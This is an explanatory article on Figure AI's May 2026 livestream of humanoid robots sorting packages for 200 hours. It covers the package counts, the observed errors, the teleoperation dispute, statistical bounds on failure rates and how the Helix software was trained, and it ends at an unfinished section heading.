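# Figure's 2026 package-sorting demonstration and the competition to sell humanoid workers

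## Humanoid robots, package sorting and the companies involved

In May 2026 Figure AI, a company in San Jose, California, streamed live video of its humanoid robots sorting packages at its headquarters. The company had planned a single eight-hour shift, but the stream lasted 200 hours, and by Figure's count the robots sorted 249,560 packages. Some viewers suspected that hidden operators were controlling the robots, and others worried about warehouse jobs.

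### Why build a robot in human shape

A humanoid robot has arms, hands, a torso and usually legs. Its makers design it for places built for people, where the doorways, stairs, shelves and workbenches suit a human's height and reach. A robot of about that size should be able to work there without anyone rebuilding the room. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents the robotics industry, says the human form could be an advantage to the extent that the surroundings fit the human body. The larger hope is for a general-purpose robot that can do many jobs. A parcel company can use a sorting machine only for sorting, whereas a humanoid might, in principle, sort parcels by day and unload trailers by night after a change of software.

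Cheaper designs can do much of the same work. Del Rey (2024) reported in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, and the robot revolution to end hard work* that Brad Porter, a former vice president of robotics at Amazon, considers wheels less costly than legs and more practical for many tasks. Porter has a commercial interest in this view because his company makes wheeled robots. But Amazon, which was testing humanoids at the time, had not decided whether to keep using them and also wanted to try other types. Stationary robot arms are another alternative. Dexterity, which sells two-armed robotic cells to parcel hubs, advertises that they fit into an existing building with minimal changes, much the same advantage that humanoid makers claim for the human shape.

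The federation's president, Takayuki Ito, expects humanoids to add to existing types of robot rather than replace them, according to IFR's *Humanoid Robots* (2025). An extract from the same position paper in Foundry Trade Journal's *Humanoid Robots* adds that single-purpose humanoids are much closer to deployment than general-purpose ones. Package sorting is therefore a slightly awkward test, because it is one task done in one place, and specialised machines already compete to do it. A robot standing at a conveyor uses its legs mostly to keep its balance and to walk away when another robot takes over. Sorting well shows that a humanoid can do one job, but the economic argument for the humanoid shape depends on the robot being able to do other jobs too.

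Makers also disagree about how closely to copy a person. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics in Oregon, told investors that the company had "never set out to build a machine that looks like a person" (O'Brien, 2026, *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*). Agility's robot, Digit, has birdlike legs and has grippers where other humanoids have fingers. But its next version will have more human-like legs, because they help it lift heavy objects from near the floor.

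A robot's humanoid shape also affects what viewers expect of it. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet*, Hurst warned that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do whatever a dancing person could do. They would not assume this of a robot arm making the same movements. Similarly, viewers of Figure's stream told the robots to take a cigarette break and judged their mistakes harshly, according to IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), a column from a professional society for robotics engineers.

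### Where the task sits in a parcel hub

A parcel hub receives packages in bulk and sends each one on towards its address. Boxes, padded envelopes and soft plastic bags arrive mixed together, often in a heap at the bottom of a chute. A person or machine picks them out one at a time (singulation) and places each on a belt that feeds the sorter (induction). A scanner reads the barcode on the label, the hub's software looks up the destination, and the sorter carries the package to the right exit. A tilt-tray sorter carries each package on a tray that tips at the exit, while a cross-belt sorter uses carriages with short belts that run sideways to unload the package.

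Figure's robots handled the packages between the heap and the scanner. Figure's *Scaling Helix* describes the goal as turning each package so that its barcode faces down, towards a scanner under the belt. Calling this "sorting" overstates the robot's role, because in a working hub the scanner and the machinery after it route the packages. The robot doesn't read addresses or choose where each package exits.

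Placing a package correctly is difficult because the robot has to find the label, which may be on any side, grasp the package, often while it is moving, and turn it over without dropping it or pushing others off the belt. Half-filled plastic bags are harder to handle than boxes because they fold and slide. A label on a wrinkled bag may not scan even when it faces the right way, so Figure's robots learned from human examples to pat such bags flat first. Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics* gives another reason for choosing the task: soft packages are hard to simulate on a computer, so developers depend more on examples from real handling.

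If the scanner cannot read a label, the package has to go round again or to a person who deals with exceptions. Figure therefore reports a barcode success rate, the share of packages placed so that the label can be scanned, alongside its speed figures.

### Figure and its competitors

Brett Adcock founded Figure in 2022. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) describes Adcock as a serial entrepreneur who did not train as a roboticist. Adcock's earlier companies were Vettery, an online recruitment marketplace, followed by Archer Aviation, which builds electric air taxis. According to the investment research firm Sacra, Adcock hired engineers for Figure from Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple, and put in $100 million of seed money.

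Figure's first robot, Figure 01, was a prototype. Figure 02 followed in 2024, with six cameras and its AI software running on board, and the company first developed package handling on this model. Figure 03, unveiled in October 2025, is the robot in the May 2026 stream. According to Sacra, it stands 5 feet 8 inches tall (about 1.73 metres), weighs 61 kilograms, can carry 20 kilograms and runs for five hours on a battery that charges through its feet. Its software, Helix 02, is a neural network that turns camera images, touch and joint readings into movement. Figure wants the same robot to work in factories, warehouses and homes. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reported in November that Adcock had told staff the design of its successor, Figure 04, was finished. Figure has not yet shown that robot in public.

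Five American competitors are the most useful to compare with Figure. Agility Robotics, which now calls itself Agility, came out of a laboratory at Oregon State University in 2015. Its robot, Digit, mainly carries totes, the plastic bins in which warehouses move goods. Apptronik, in Texas, makes the humanoid Apollo and offers its robots for sale or rent. Tesla is developing Optimus, which it plans to use in its own factories and later sell. Boston Dynamics, owned by the carmaker Hyundai, makes the electric Atlas for industrial work. 1X makes Neo, a robot for the home.

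The main Chinese companies are UBTECH, AgiBot and Unitree. UBTECH, in Shenzhen, aims its larger humanoids at factories. AgiBot, in Shanghai, makes humanoids for factories, shops and entertainment. Unitree, in Hangzhou, is known for low prices and for athletic robots that run and box. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), AgiBot executives called 2026 the industry's first year of real deployment. AsiaOne's *Beyond marathons and backflips, China's robots face a commercial test* (2026), published ahead of a robot conference in Beijing that August, was more cautious. It described makers who had impressed investors for two years but now had to prove that their machines could reliably do work of economic value. Figure's stream was an attempt to prove the same about its own robots.

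### The terms of the argument

Teleoperation means that a person controls a robot from a distance. If the person does this live, a video of the robot mostly shows the operator's skill. People also teleoperate robots beforehand to record examples from which the software learns. Figure trained its package handling on such examples. A robot trained this way can then work autonomously, even if people steered it earlier to record them.

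An intervention is any human action needed to keep a robot working, from sending a remote command to freeing a stuck package by hand. Interventions add to the cost of a robot because someone must be paid to stay close enough to make them. *给机器人算“绩效”* (胡, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports an interview in which Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of AgiBot, said that customers will never buy robots in large numbers if every one sold needs a "nanny".

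Throughput is the number of packages handled per hour. Figure usually gives the inverse, seconds per package, so four seconds per package is 900 an hour. Excluding the time someone spends resetting the system makes the robot look faster than it is, so Figure included that time in its early tests.

Uptime is the share of scheduled time in which a robot or a workstation is doing its job. It matters which is meant, because if three robots take turns at one belt, the workstation may be busy all day while each robot works a third of it, and the buyer has to pay for all three. A robot that is switched on is also not necessarily working, since total powered-on time often hides operator interventions, resets and pauses for overheating, as O'Shei (2026) pointed out in *Measuring robot fleets by autonomous hours over shipments*.

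AgiBot proposed in October 2026 to combine several of these quantities in one measure, which it calls the Worken:

Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output relative to a person

Ten robots that each work eight hours unaided, at half a person's rate, would score 40, equivalent to 40 hours of human work. Robots in storage and hours under remote control don't count. O'Shei considers the rate relative to a person's the contentious factor, because it depends on how narrowly one defines the task. A person at a sorting belt also copes with odd packaging and badly placed bins without reconfiguration, which a comparison of seconds per package leaves out.

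A pilot is a limited trial at a customer's site, paid or unpaid, to find out whether a robot is worth buying. A commercial deployment is routine work at a customer's site under a paid contract. The logistics company GXO went through both stages with Agility, starting with a pilot in late 2023 and signing a multi-year agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). That agreement is an example of robots as a service, in which the customer rents the robots for a regular fee that covers maintenance and software. The two stages can overlap. Manufacturers in what Agility calls paid application programmes pay the company while they are still finding out what the robot can do.

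### What a buyer can go on

Evidence about humanoid robots comes in many grades, and a company looking to buy will usually meet the weaker ones first.

- An edited video shows that the robot did something at least once. It may leave out failed attempts and live teleoperation, and it may run at two or four times the real speed. Dipam Patel, a robotics researcher at Purdue University, advised readers of Ars Technica to doubt that a robot is autonomous unless the company explicitly calls it so.
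- A long livestream is better on endurance, since viewers can watch for stoppages and count packages themselves. It cannot by itself rule out an operator off camera, which is why TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* could report that some people doubted what they had seen.
- The maker's own measurements put numbers on speed and accuracy, and can show which change to the software produced which gain. The maker also picks the packages and decides what counts as an error.
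- A contest with a person gives a direct comparison of pace on the same task, for as long as the contest lasts.
- Trials in unfamiliar places test whether a skill carries over. Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder, said that many robot models succeed almost every time in a fixed setting after enough training there, but that the rate can drop markedly once the objects or surroundings change a little, as 刘 (2026), in *人形机器人进入生产力验证期，离ChatGPT时刻还有多远？*, reported, also for Yicai. Sergey Levine of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-founded the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told Ars Technica that the real measure is "quantitative, large-scale evaluations" in real-world environments.
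- Pilots bring in the customer's own packages, floor and staff. They are short, though, and the maker's engineers may be on hand throughout.
- A commercial deployment shows that a customer will pay for the work, and a renewal or a second site shows that it was satisfied after seeing the costs. Hours worked and interventions per shift would tell other buyers more, if the customer were willing to publish them.
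- Production and shipment figures measure a maker's ability to build robots. Some of those robots go to laboratories, to shows or into storage, and Peng himself said that building more robots does not add the same amount of productive work to the world.
- Orders are promises, often with conditions. Agility's orders for its next robot depend on contractual milestones and on the robot's meeting its specifications.
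- Audited accounts show what customers actually paid and what it cost the maker to earn it, although they reveal little about how well any one robot works. Agility began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026, and the documents for its listing put revenue and losses next to those orders, as Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026) reported. Figure is privately held, so outsiders have no comparable accounts to check its claims against.

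## The May 2026 livestream: what was done and what was counted

### From a challenge to 200 hours

The livestream grew out of an argument on social media. Scott Walter, a simulation pioneer who co-founded Deneb Robotics in 1985, wrote that humanoids would have "limited utility" until they could match human speed and work an eight-hour shift without intervention, according to Glitchwire's *Figure's F.03 humanoids run 24 hours without a failure* (2026). Brett Adcock replied, "We already do this every day at Figure." Challenged to "Prove it", he promised a livestream for the next day. RoboHorizon's *Figure CEO Claims 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts, Vows Livestream to Prove It* (2026) reported the exchange and noted that no single robot with a five-hour battery could work the full shift without being recharged or replaced.

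Figure got round this by putting three robots on one job. The stream began on the morning of 13 May, California time, at the company's headquarters, which some reports place in Sunnyvale rather than San Jose. One robot worked while two others waited on chargers in the background, according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, which summarises reporting by Business Insider. The working robot took a package from a chute on its left, turned it label down and pushed it onto a conveyor belt on its right. *I'm Watching a Humanoid Robot Sort Packages* (Pain, 2026), a blog post from the stream's second week, describes the robot leaning forward for packages slightly out of reach and swinging cardboard boxes round on its fingertips.

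When a robot's battery ran low, it signalled for a replacement and walked to a wireless charger, and another robot took its place at the belt. Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids' viral trial run* reported that Adcock put the battery cycle at four hours, but the turns were often shorter. In *Figure 03 8 hour shift livestream (sorting packages)*, a running commentary on a robotics club's mailing list, Timm (2026) noted one-hour turns on the first day and guessed that the robots needed to cool down as well as recharge. ForkLog's *Figure AI's robots defeated by human in parcel sorting contest* reported that during a ten-hour contest with an intern, one robot replaced another after about an hour and the next change came more than three hours later.

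The Asia Business Daily's *Will Parcel Sorting Part-Time Jobs Disappear?* says that a robot named Gary stopped after 7 hours 44 minutes and about 10,000 packages, which is longer than any reported battery life. The whole workstation handled about 10,000 packages in its first 7 hours 44 minutes, so the newspaper probably mistook the stream's running time and package count for Gary's.

Figure said that Helix 02 triggers an automatic reset if a robot gets stuck or meets a situation too unlike its training, according to Fox News' *Humanoid robots work nonstop package test*. It also said that a robot with a hardware or software fault can walk away for maintenance while another takes its place. Pain saw resets in which the robot raised its arms to chest height, repositioned its feet, paused and started again.

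The robots got through the first eight hours, and Figure let them continue. After 24 hours Adcock wrote, "This is uncharted territory." The company then said it would keep going until something failed. Traders Union's *Brett Adcock* reported this aim at the 50-hour mark, and OODA Loop's *Figure AI's humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* interpreted failure as a robot physically breaking down. Adcock thought a failure was likely, writing that "statistically we probably will at some point".

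The robots on duty changed during the run. Viewers had named the first three Bob, Frank and Gary, and Figure gave them name tags. On the afternoon of 14 May the company swapped Frank for a robot called Rose, and Timm could find no explanation. Jungco (2026), in *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*, counted four robots. The Rundown Robotics' *Figure's humanoid bingewatch is still ongoing* listed five on 18 May, with Jim as the fifth. heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*, written after the run, gives the number as three but names them as Bob, Jim and Rose. These reports are consistent if three robots shared the job at any one time and Figure brought in others over the eight days. Notebookcheck's *Simply fascinating* reported Frank back on duty around 21 May, though this may have been a different robot wearing the same name tag.

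The run ended at 200 hours, on the evening of 21 May in California. *Three Shifts of Eight Hours, No Food or Sleep for 200 Hours*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that staff counted down and opened champagne, and that the robot at the belt raised both arms and walked away. The newspaper's dates for the run, 14 to 22 May, are correct in Korean time. Figure had announced that the run would end when the robots failed, but it stopped at a round number instead, so nobody knows how much longer they would have lasted.

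### The package counts

The stream showed a running package counter, and Adcock occasionally posted totals. Ticong (2026), in *Figure AI's Robots Work 17-Hour Shift, Sort 22,000 Packages*, gives one of the earliest. Traders Union's *Brett Adcock notes humanoid robots have sorted over 28000 packages continuously* relays a post from 22 hours in, and The Machine Herald's *Figure AI Streams a Fleet of Humanoids Sorting Packages* collects later totals from several outlets. Dividing each total by the hours elapsed gives the average rate up to that point.

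| Hours into the run | Packages | Average per hour | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | over 22,000 | 1,290 | Ticong |
| 22 | over 28,000 | 1,270 | Traders Union |
| 24 | over 30,000 | 1,250 | Humanoid Guide |
| 26 | 33,137 | 1,270 | The Machine Herald |
| 30 | over 38,000 | 1,270 | Jungco |
| 50 | close to 60,000 | 1,200 | Bloomberg |
| 50 | over 63,000 | 1,260 | Traders Union |
| 72 | 88,000 | 1,220 | OODA Loop |
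| 81 | 101,391 | 1,250 | The Machine Herald |
| 110 | over 140,000 | 1,270 | The Rundown Robotics |
| 200 | 249,560 | 1,250 | heise online |

The reported totals differ only slightly, mostly because of rounding. Some outlets gave 28,000 as the total at 24 hours, but that number was already two hours old. The two totals for 50 hours differ by at least 3,000, and the higher one fits better with the counts before and after it. The 88,000 reported at 72 hours was probably a little out of date too, since otherwise the robots would have had to sort nearly 1,500 packages an hour to reach 101,391 nine hours later.

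The three exact readings show that the average pace did not fall after hour 81. The robots placed 68,254 packages between hours 26 and 81, or about 1,240 an hour, and 148,169 between hours 81 and 200, or about 1,245 an hour. Over the full 200 hours, including hand-overs and resets, they averaged just under 2.9 seconds per package, close to the three seconds that Figure gives for a person. Timm thought the counter was missing some packages.

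The total is a poorer guide to how much useful sorting the robots did, because they kept handling the same packages. The belt carried the packages round in a circuit, as the investor Jesse Coors-Blankenship explained to Business Insider. According to Humanoid Guide, he saw the run as a test of reliability, not a realistic measure of throughput in a busy warehouse. The 249,560 "packages" are placements, and the number of different packages was presumably far smaller. A package that went past the scanner with its label on the side returned to the chute, without the extra handling it would need in a working hub. Because the stock of packages was fixed, the robots also avoided most of the torn bags and odd shapes that arrive in a day's real freight.

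The counter also does not distinguish good placements from bad ones. The Machine Herald noted that the coverage it had gathered did not report the mix of packages or the misplacement rate in detail. Adcock told Bloomberg that turning barcodes towards the scanner 90% of the time was a goal, which suggests that the robots had not yet reached it. Even at 90%, about 25,000 placements would have left the barcode where the scanner could not read it.

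### What viewers saw go wrong

In its reports of the run, Figure counted only events that stopped the work as failures. heise online relays Adcock's statement that there were no failures in 200 hours, but adds that robots dropped packages on the floor or put them down wrongly, which it classes as minor errors. Human Progress' *Humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure* quotes the news site Interesting Engineering's narrower claim that the robots had no "hardware failure".

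Viewers saw many smaller errors. Pain, watching on 20 May, noticed that the robot often misjudged depth and closed its hand about an inch short of the package. After five or six misses in a row, it reset. With some arrangements of packages, it switched back and forth between them until one moved or it reset. Viewers quoted by The Asia Business Daily joked that a robot in this state was having a meltdown. Timm found the robots almost perfect at orienting soft packages, which had been considered the harder kind, but saw them put many boxes on the belt with the label facing sideways.

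Packages also fell off the belt. Timm saw one fall on the first day, and Pain estimated that the robot flung about one in every hundred over the side. If this one viewer's casual estimate held for the whole run, the robots threw off about 2,500 packages, or 12 an hour. The packages circulated on a loop, so someone presumably had to put the fallen ones back to keep the supply from shrinking.

Pain also suspected that someone was nudging packages down the chute when the robot got stuck: "I think there's person off-camera with what looks like a broom handle". This bears directly on Walter's challenge, because it would mean the robots needed human intervention to keep working, even though nobody was controlling them. No other published account confirms it, and Pain's wording shows that he was unsure. But viewers could easily have missed such help because the camera pointed at the robot.

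TechRadar's reviewer, who watched part of the first eight hours, gave a more favorable account and saw only a couple of packages go wrong. The accounts may differ because of when each person watched and how closely. Measuring the error rate properly would require checking every placement in several randomly chosen hours of the recording.

Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, gave the best-known criticism. Howard told Business Insider that it was impressive that the robots had kept going so long without an apparent failure, but that they still looked more like a "science project" than machines ready for real logistics. Howard had seen packages go onto the belt with the barcode facing the wrong way, and one get knocked off. The other half of the criticism was that the robots were doing only one small part of package sorting, while a logistics centre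 also needs someone to recognise and deal with exceptions. Jonathan Hurst of Agility said that his company had done the same thing two years earlier.

### The dispute over teleoperation

Many viewers suspected that hidden people were steering the robots. At one point a robot seemed to touch its head, and sceptics thought it was copying an operator adjusting a virtual-reality headset. Adcock denied this in a Bloomberg television interview on 15 May, saying, "There's absolutely no teleoperation into this". Adcock said that the software ran entirely on the robot, and that the robot moved its left hand up and out of the way when it turned left to fetch packages. Viewers could see it do so on every turn.

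Pain's account supports that explanation. Without discussing the dispute, Pain described the robot lifting its left arm to avoid clipping a metal wall whenever it turned towards the chute. A movement that has an obvious purpose and recurs at the same point in every cycle is poor evidence that someone in a headset was controlling the robot. TechRadar's reviewer also rejected the headset theory, but added that Figure had no reason to lie. It does have one, because investors value the company at about $39 billion, largely on the promise that its robots can work by themselves.

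The steady pace is better evidence for Figure. People usually work more slowly through a robot than with their own hands. Figure would have needed a team of very skilled operators who worked in shifts, kept the average under three seconds per package for eight days and nights, and all kept the secret. The clumsy errors are harder to interpret. Repeatedly missing a package by an inch looks like a software fault, but an operator judging distance through cameras could make the same mistake.

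The stream did rule out some other tricks. Timm first said Figure would have been wiser to record the footage in advance, but took this back as the run neared 24 hours and the robots were wearing name tags. Viewers had only just invented the names on the tags, so Figure could not have filmed those scenes beforehand. A live broadcast also runs at normal speed, so the video could not have been sped up, a problem Ars Technica warned about in its June guide to robot demonstrations. Because Adcock had announced the attempt in advance, an early breakdown would have been public.

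Video of a robot cannot show where its commands come from. Figure repeatedly and explicitly said that its robots were autonomous, which is the assurance Dipam Patel tells viewers to look for. That makes it easier to hold the company to the claim but doesn't verify it. An outside engineer could easily have checked it by cutting the robots' network connections and seeing whether they kept working. Jungco and Ticong both pointed out that the results came from Figure's own broadcast, not an independent audit. It seems likely that the robots worked without live teleoperation, but the broom handle makes it less clear whether they worked without any human help.

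In the guide, Patel also suggests asking whether the robot is in a completely new setting or is repeating a task in the place where it learned it. The first would be much more impressive. Sergey Levine gave the example of a robot that can pour a glass of wine. He considers pouring from any bottle into any glass, anywhere, much harder than a backflip in a single staged demonstration. Figure's robots repeated a task the company had been developing since its previous model, at its own headquarters, with a prepared belt and a fixed stock of packages. Another thousand hours there would have provided more evidence of endurance, but almost none of whether the robots could work at a different chute in someone else's building.

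### What 200 hours without a stoppage implies

Suppose that Figure's claim is right and the work never stopped. This still leaves a good deal of room for stoppages in future. If they occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no stoppages) = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = ln(20)/T, which is very nearly 3/T. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For the livestream,

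λ = 3/200 = 0.015 stoppages per hour, or one every 67 hours

A workstation that stopped every 67 hours on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of running for 200 hours without stopping. The true rate of stoppages could be much lower, but the run is too short to show it.

A stoppage every 67 hours might be tolerable at one workstation, but a site with 100 workstations would have up to 1.5 an hour, or 36 in 24 hours. Figure would need about 7,200 hours without a stoppage to show with the same confidence that such a site would average no more than one a day. That would take 300 days at one workstation, or three days at 100 running together.

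The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant, which is doubtful for machines that wear out. Only one robot worked at a time, so three to five robots shared the 200 hours, averaging about 40 to 67 hours each. A robot working two shifts a day would reach that within its first week. Joints and hands that wear out after a few thousand hours would have appeared to work normally on the stream.

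Because Figure swapped robots, the bound applies to a workstation with spare robots, not to any one robot. If a robot's hand had broken on the second day and another robot had replaced it, the work would have continued and Figure could still have reported no failures. Nobody outside the company knows why Frank left on 14 May. If a fault was the reason, there was at least one robot fault in 200 working hours. With exactly one, the 95% upper bound on the fault rate is about 4.74/200 per hour, or one fault every 42 hours of work. At that upper bound, technicians covering 100 workstations would have more than two faults an hour to deal with. A buyer needs to know the robot fault rate as well as the rate at which the work stops.

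Figure's definition of a failure matters just as much. Users of the betting site Polymarket used a stricter one, which counted any two-minute period in which the package counter did not rise, a gap of about 41 packages at the robots' usual pace. Early on 18 May by Greenwich time, around 109 hours into the run, the price of a bet on 200 hours without such a failure fell to 1 cent, implying a 1% probability, according to Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run for at least 200 hours without failure?* (2026). The price of a bet on 100 to 200 hours rose to 99 cents, as Orrery's *Will Figure's F.03 robots run between 100 and 200 hours without failure?* recorded. Traders may have seen the counter stand still for two minutes, or they may have expected Figure to end the stream early, which would have settled the bets the same way. Very little money was at stake, and neither price is a confirmed result.

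Even under a two-minute rule, Figure would not count errors that leave the belt moving, such as throwing a package onto the floor, as failures. If Pain's estimate of one package in a hundred is roughly right, robots at 100 workstations would throw about 1,250 packages an hour onto the floor.

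## How the robots sort, and what Figure's own tests measured

### From camera image to movement

Helix 02, the software on the robots, produced both the steady pace and the clumsy misses of the May 2026 run. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers that run at different speeds. System 2 interprets the scene and sets a goal. System 1 turns that goal and the sensor readings into a target position for every joint, 200 times a second. System 0 keeps the robot balanced and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure demonstrated this design on kitchen chores and small objects. The company's detailed accounts of sorting are older and cover an earlier robot, Figure 02, though the newer robots probably sort similarly.

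Cameras in the robot's head record a package, such as a half-filled plastic bag at the bottom of the chute, while sensors in the joints report the positions of the arms, legs and fingers. System 2 is a vision-language model, a neural network first trained on images and text from the internet. It condenses the scene and the instruction into a list of numbers (a latent vector), which System 1 takes as its goal. Figure's *Helix* describes the original version, in which System 2 had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and updated the list seven to nine times a second. System 1 had only 80 million, so it could run fast enough to react to a sliding bag, using the most recent list instead of waiting for a new one. In sorting, the goal hardly changes from one package to the next, so System 2 probably matters less than it would in a kitchen.

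System 1 guides the hand to the bag. The closing fingers hide part of the bag from the head cameras, but Figure 03 also has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. System 1 uses all these readings to turn the bag label-down and push it onto the belt.

Leaning towards the chute shifts the robot's weight, and System 0 has to compensate. System 0 is a small network with 10 million parameters, trained on over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement converted to fit the robot's joints. Figure trained it to follow these movements while keeping the robot balanced, using more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. Physical conditions varied between environments so that the network would also work on real robots, which all differ slightly. The company says System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. At the May pace of about 2.9 seconds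 per package, System 1 produces about 580 sets of joint targets per package, and System 0 produces about 2,900 sets of motor commands.

The networks learned from examples, rather than hand-written rules, to find the label, turn the package and check the result. Figure's reports describe no separate check that the label is facing down before the robot lets go, so the robot can put a box with its label on the side onto the belt as smoothly as a correctly placed one.

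### Learning from people who steer robots

An operator records the teleoperated examples for sorting by steering a robot through the job while a computer stores the sensor readings and the operator's command at each moment. Training then adjusts the network until it produces commands close to the operator's when given the same readings. Researchers call this imitation learning. For the original Helix, Figure collected about 500 hours of such recordings, covering many household tasks. It then used another AI model to generate an instruction that could have led to the action in each clip, to teach the robot to connect words with movements.

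Teleoperation for training costs much less per package than teleoperation during work. Operators may record examples for a few dozen hours, after which Figure can copy the trained network to any number of robots. If an operator steers a robot at the belt instead, that person has to handle every package, and the customer pays for a person as well as a machine. Training on people's movements also helps explain why the robots on the livestream looked so human. The robots will reproduce some of people's habits, so a lifelike gesture is weak evidence that someone is steering a robot at that moment.

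Figure removed slow, missed and failed attempts from its training examples, but kept those in which the operator recovered from bad luck, such as a package sliding away, since the robot would need to recover too. It also worked with the operators to make their techniques more alike. A network trained on the selected examples handled packages 40% faster than one trained on the unfiltered set, despite having a third less data. Figure concluded that eight hours of good demonstrations were enough for a usable sorting skill. Removing slow examples could also remove careful ones, since an operator who turns a box twice to find its label is slower than one who guesses. Figure does not say whether its filter took account of where the label ended up.

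### The faults that Figure tried to fix

Early versions of the sorting software used one camera image at a time, which gives little information about distance, and the robot's hand often closed in the wrong place. Figure then added stereo vision, which uses two cameras set slightly apart. A package appears at a slightly different position in each camera's image, and the size of the difference depends on how far away the package is. According to Figure, the stereo version handled 60% more packages in a given time than versions without stereo vision. It could also handle flat envelopes, which were missing from its training data. But depth probably remained a weakness in May 2026, when the blogger Pain saw robots close their hands an inch short of a package.

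Images from a single moment also don't show which sides of a package the robot has already seen, so it may inspect the same side twice. Figure therefore gave System 1 a visual memory that combines information from recent video frames. If the edge of a label came into view a moment earlier, the network can turn the package back to that angle. Figure reports that this saved about half a second per package. The memory covers only a short time, which may be why the robot Pain saw switched back and forth between two packages.

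Long pauses were another problem. The network plans a short sequence of movements, called an action chunk, carries it out and then plans again. Figure attributes the pauses to the network having no measure of how long the robot had been in one position. If a demonstrator once hesitated in that position, the network could presumably learn to hesitate too, and would repeat the pause because nothing in the image changed. Longer chunks would carry the robot through the pause but make it slower to react when a package moved. Figure instead added a state history, a record of recent hand, torso and head positions, which allowed the robot to plan more often without losing track of the movement it had started.

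Force feedback measures how hard the robot is pushing or gripping, which the cameras can't. A robot pressing a package onto the belt may push too hard and lose its balance, or squeeze a box more than it needs to. The network can use the force readings to stop a downward movement when the hand meets the belt. Figure credits state history and force feedback together with raising barcode success to 94%. Its text doesn't separate their effects, so force feedback may have contributed a lot or very little.

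Self-calibration was important for the livestream because at least three robots took turns. No two robots are exactly alike, and if one robot's camera sits a fraction of a degree off, a movement learned on another will miss. Figure had already described its solution in its first report on sorting. It trained a network to estimate the position and angle of the hands from the robot's own cameras, so that each robot can correct for its own differences. The company says a skill learned on one robot then worked on several others at a "comparable level", but gives no success rates for each robot.

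### Playing a movement faster

Figure also found a way to speed up the robots without retraining them. System 1 plans a movement as a series of positions 5 milliseconds apart, so a one-second movement has 200 of them. The software replaces these with 160 positions along the same path and plays them at the original rate:

160 positions ÷ 200 per second = 0.8 seconds

Most of the new positions fall between two old ones, so the software calculates them along a straight line between the two. Position 1 in the new plan corresponds to position 1.25 in the old one, so it is three quarters of old position 1 plus one quarter of old position 2. Every four steps in the new plan cover the same distance as five in the old one.

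Figure calls this a 20% speed-up because the movement takes 20% less time, but the hand moves 25% faster (1/0.8 = 1.25). Acceleration rises with the square of that number, to about 1.56 times the original, so the motors have to push much harder to start and stop the arm on time. But a bag the robot flicks into the air still takes just as long to fall.

These effects probably explain the limit Figure found. The technique worked well up to a 50% speed-up, but beyond that the movements became too imprecise and the robot needed frequent resets. If Figure uses the term as it did for the 20% case, a 50% speed-up means each movement takes half the time, with twice the speed and four times the acceleration.

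When sped up by 50%, the robot handled packages faster than the people whose demonstrations it had learned from, but those people were operating a robot rather than sorting by hand. Figure's measure, normalised effective throughput, divides the robot's rate by the rate in the demonstrations and includes time spent on resets. It ignores whether the label faces the scanner. A robot could therefore score higher by working faster even if it left more labels facing the wrong way, as long as nobody had to reset it.

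### The 2025 tests

About three months after its first report on sorting, Figure published tests that measured speed and barcode success together. By then the robots were handling padded envelopes and soft bags as well as boxes. Figure trained the same network design on about 10, 20, 40 and 60 hours of demonstrations, and separately tried a larger network on the 60-hour set. The hourly rates in the table are calculated from the seconds per package.

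| Version | Seconds per package | Packages per hour | Barcode success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, simpler packages | about 5.0 | 720 | about 70% |
| 10 hours of demonstrations | 6.84 | 526 | 88.2% |
| 60 hours | 4.31 | 835 | 94.4% |
| 60 hours, larger network | 4.05 | 889 | above 92% |
| Livestream, May 2026 | about 2.9 | 1,250 | not published |

Training on more demonstrations made the robot both faster and more accurate. With six times as much data, it handled 58% more packages an hour, and the share of labels it got wrong fell from 11.8% to 5.6%. A robot that finds the label at the first attempt saves time and makes fewer mistakes. Figure took the steady improvement as a sign that the network still had too little data.

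For the larger network, Figure's summary puts a time of 4.05 seconds per package next to a success rate of about 95%, but those results came from different robots. Further down, the report gives 94.4% for the robot that took 4.31 seconds and only "above 92%" for the faster one. If the true rate was close to 92%, the faster robot placed about 818 packages correctly and 71 wrongly per hour, against 788 and 47 for the slower one. A hub using the faster robot would gain 30 correct placements an hour but have 24 more errors to fix. Whether the extra speed is worthwhile depends on what it costs to send a package round again.

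The difference could also be due to chance, which readers can't rule out because Figure gives neither the number of packages in each test nor error bars. Distinguishing 94.4% from 92% with 95% confidence would take about 850 packages per version, or only about an hour of sorting by each. Figure also doesn't say whether it trained each version more than once, which matters because two networks trained on the same data can perform differently.

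The company published even less about Helix 02. Its main demonstration was a four-minute video of a robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* pointed out that Figure gave no error rates and didn't say how many attempts the footage took.

### Whether speed cost accuracy

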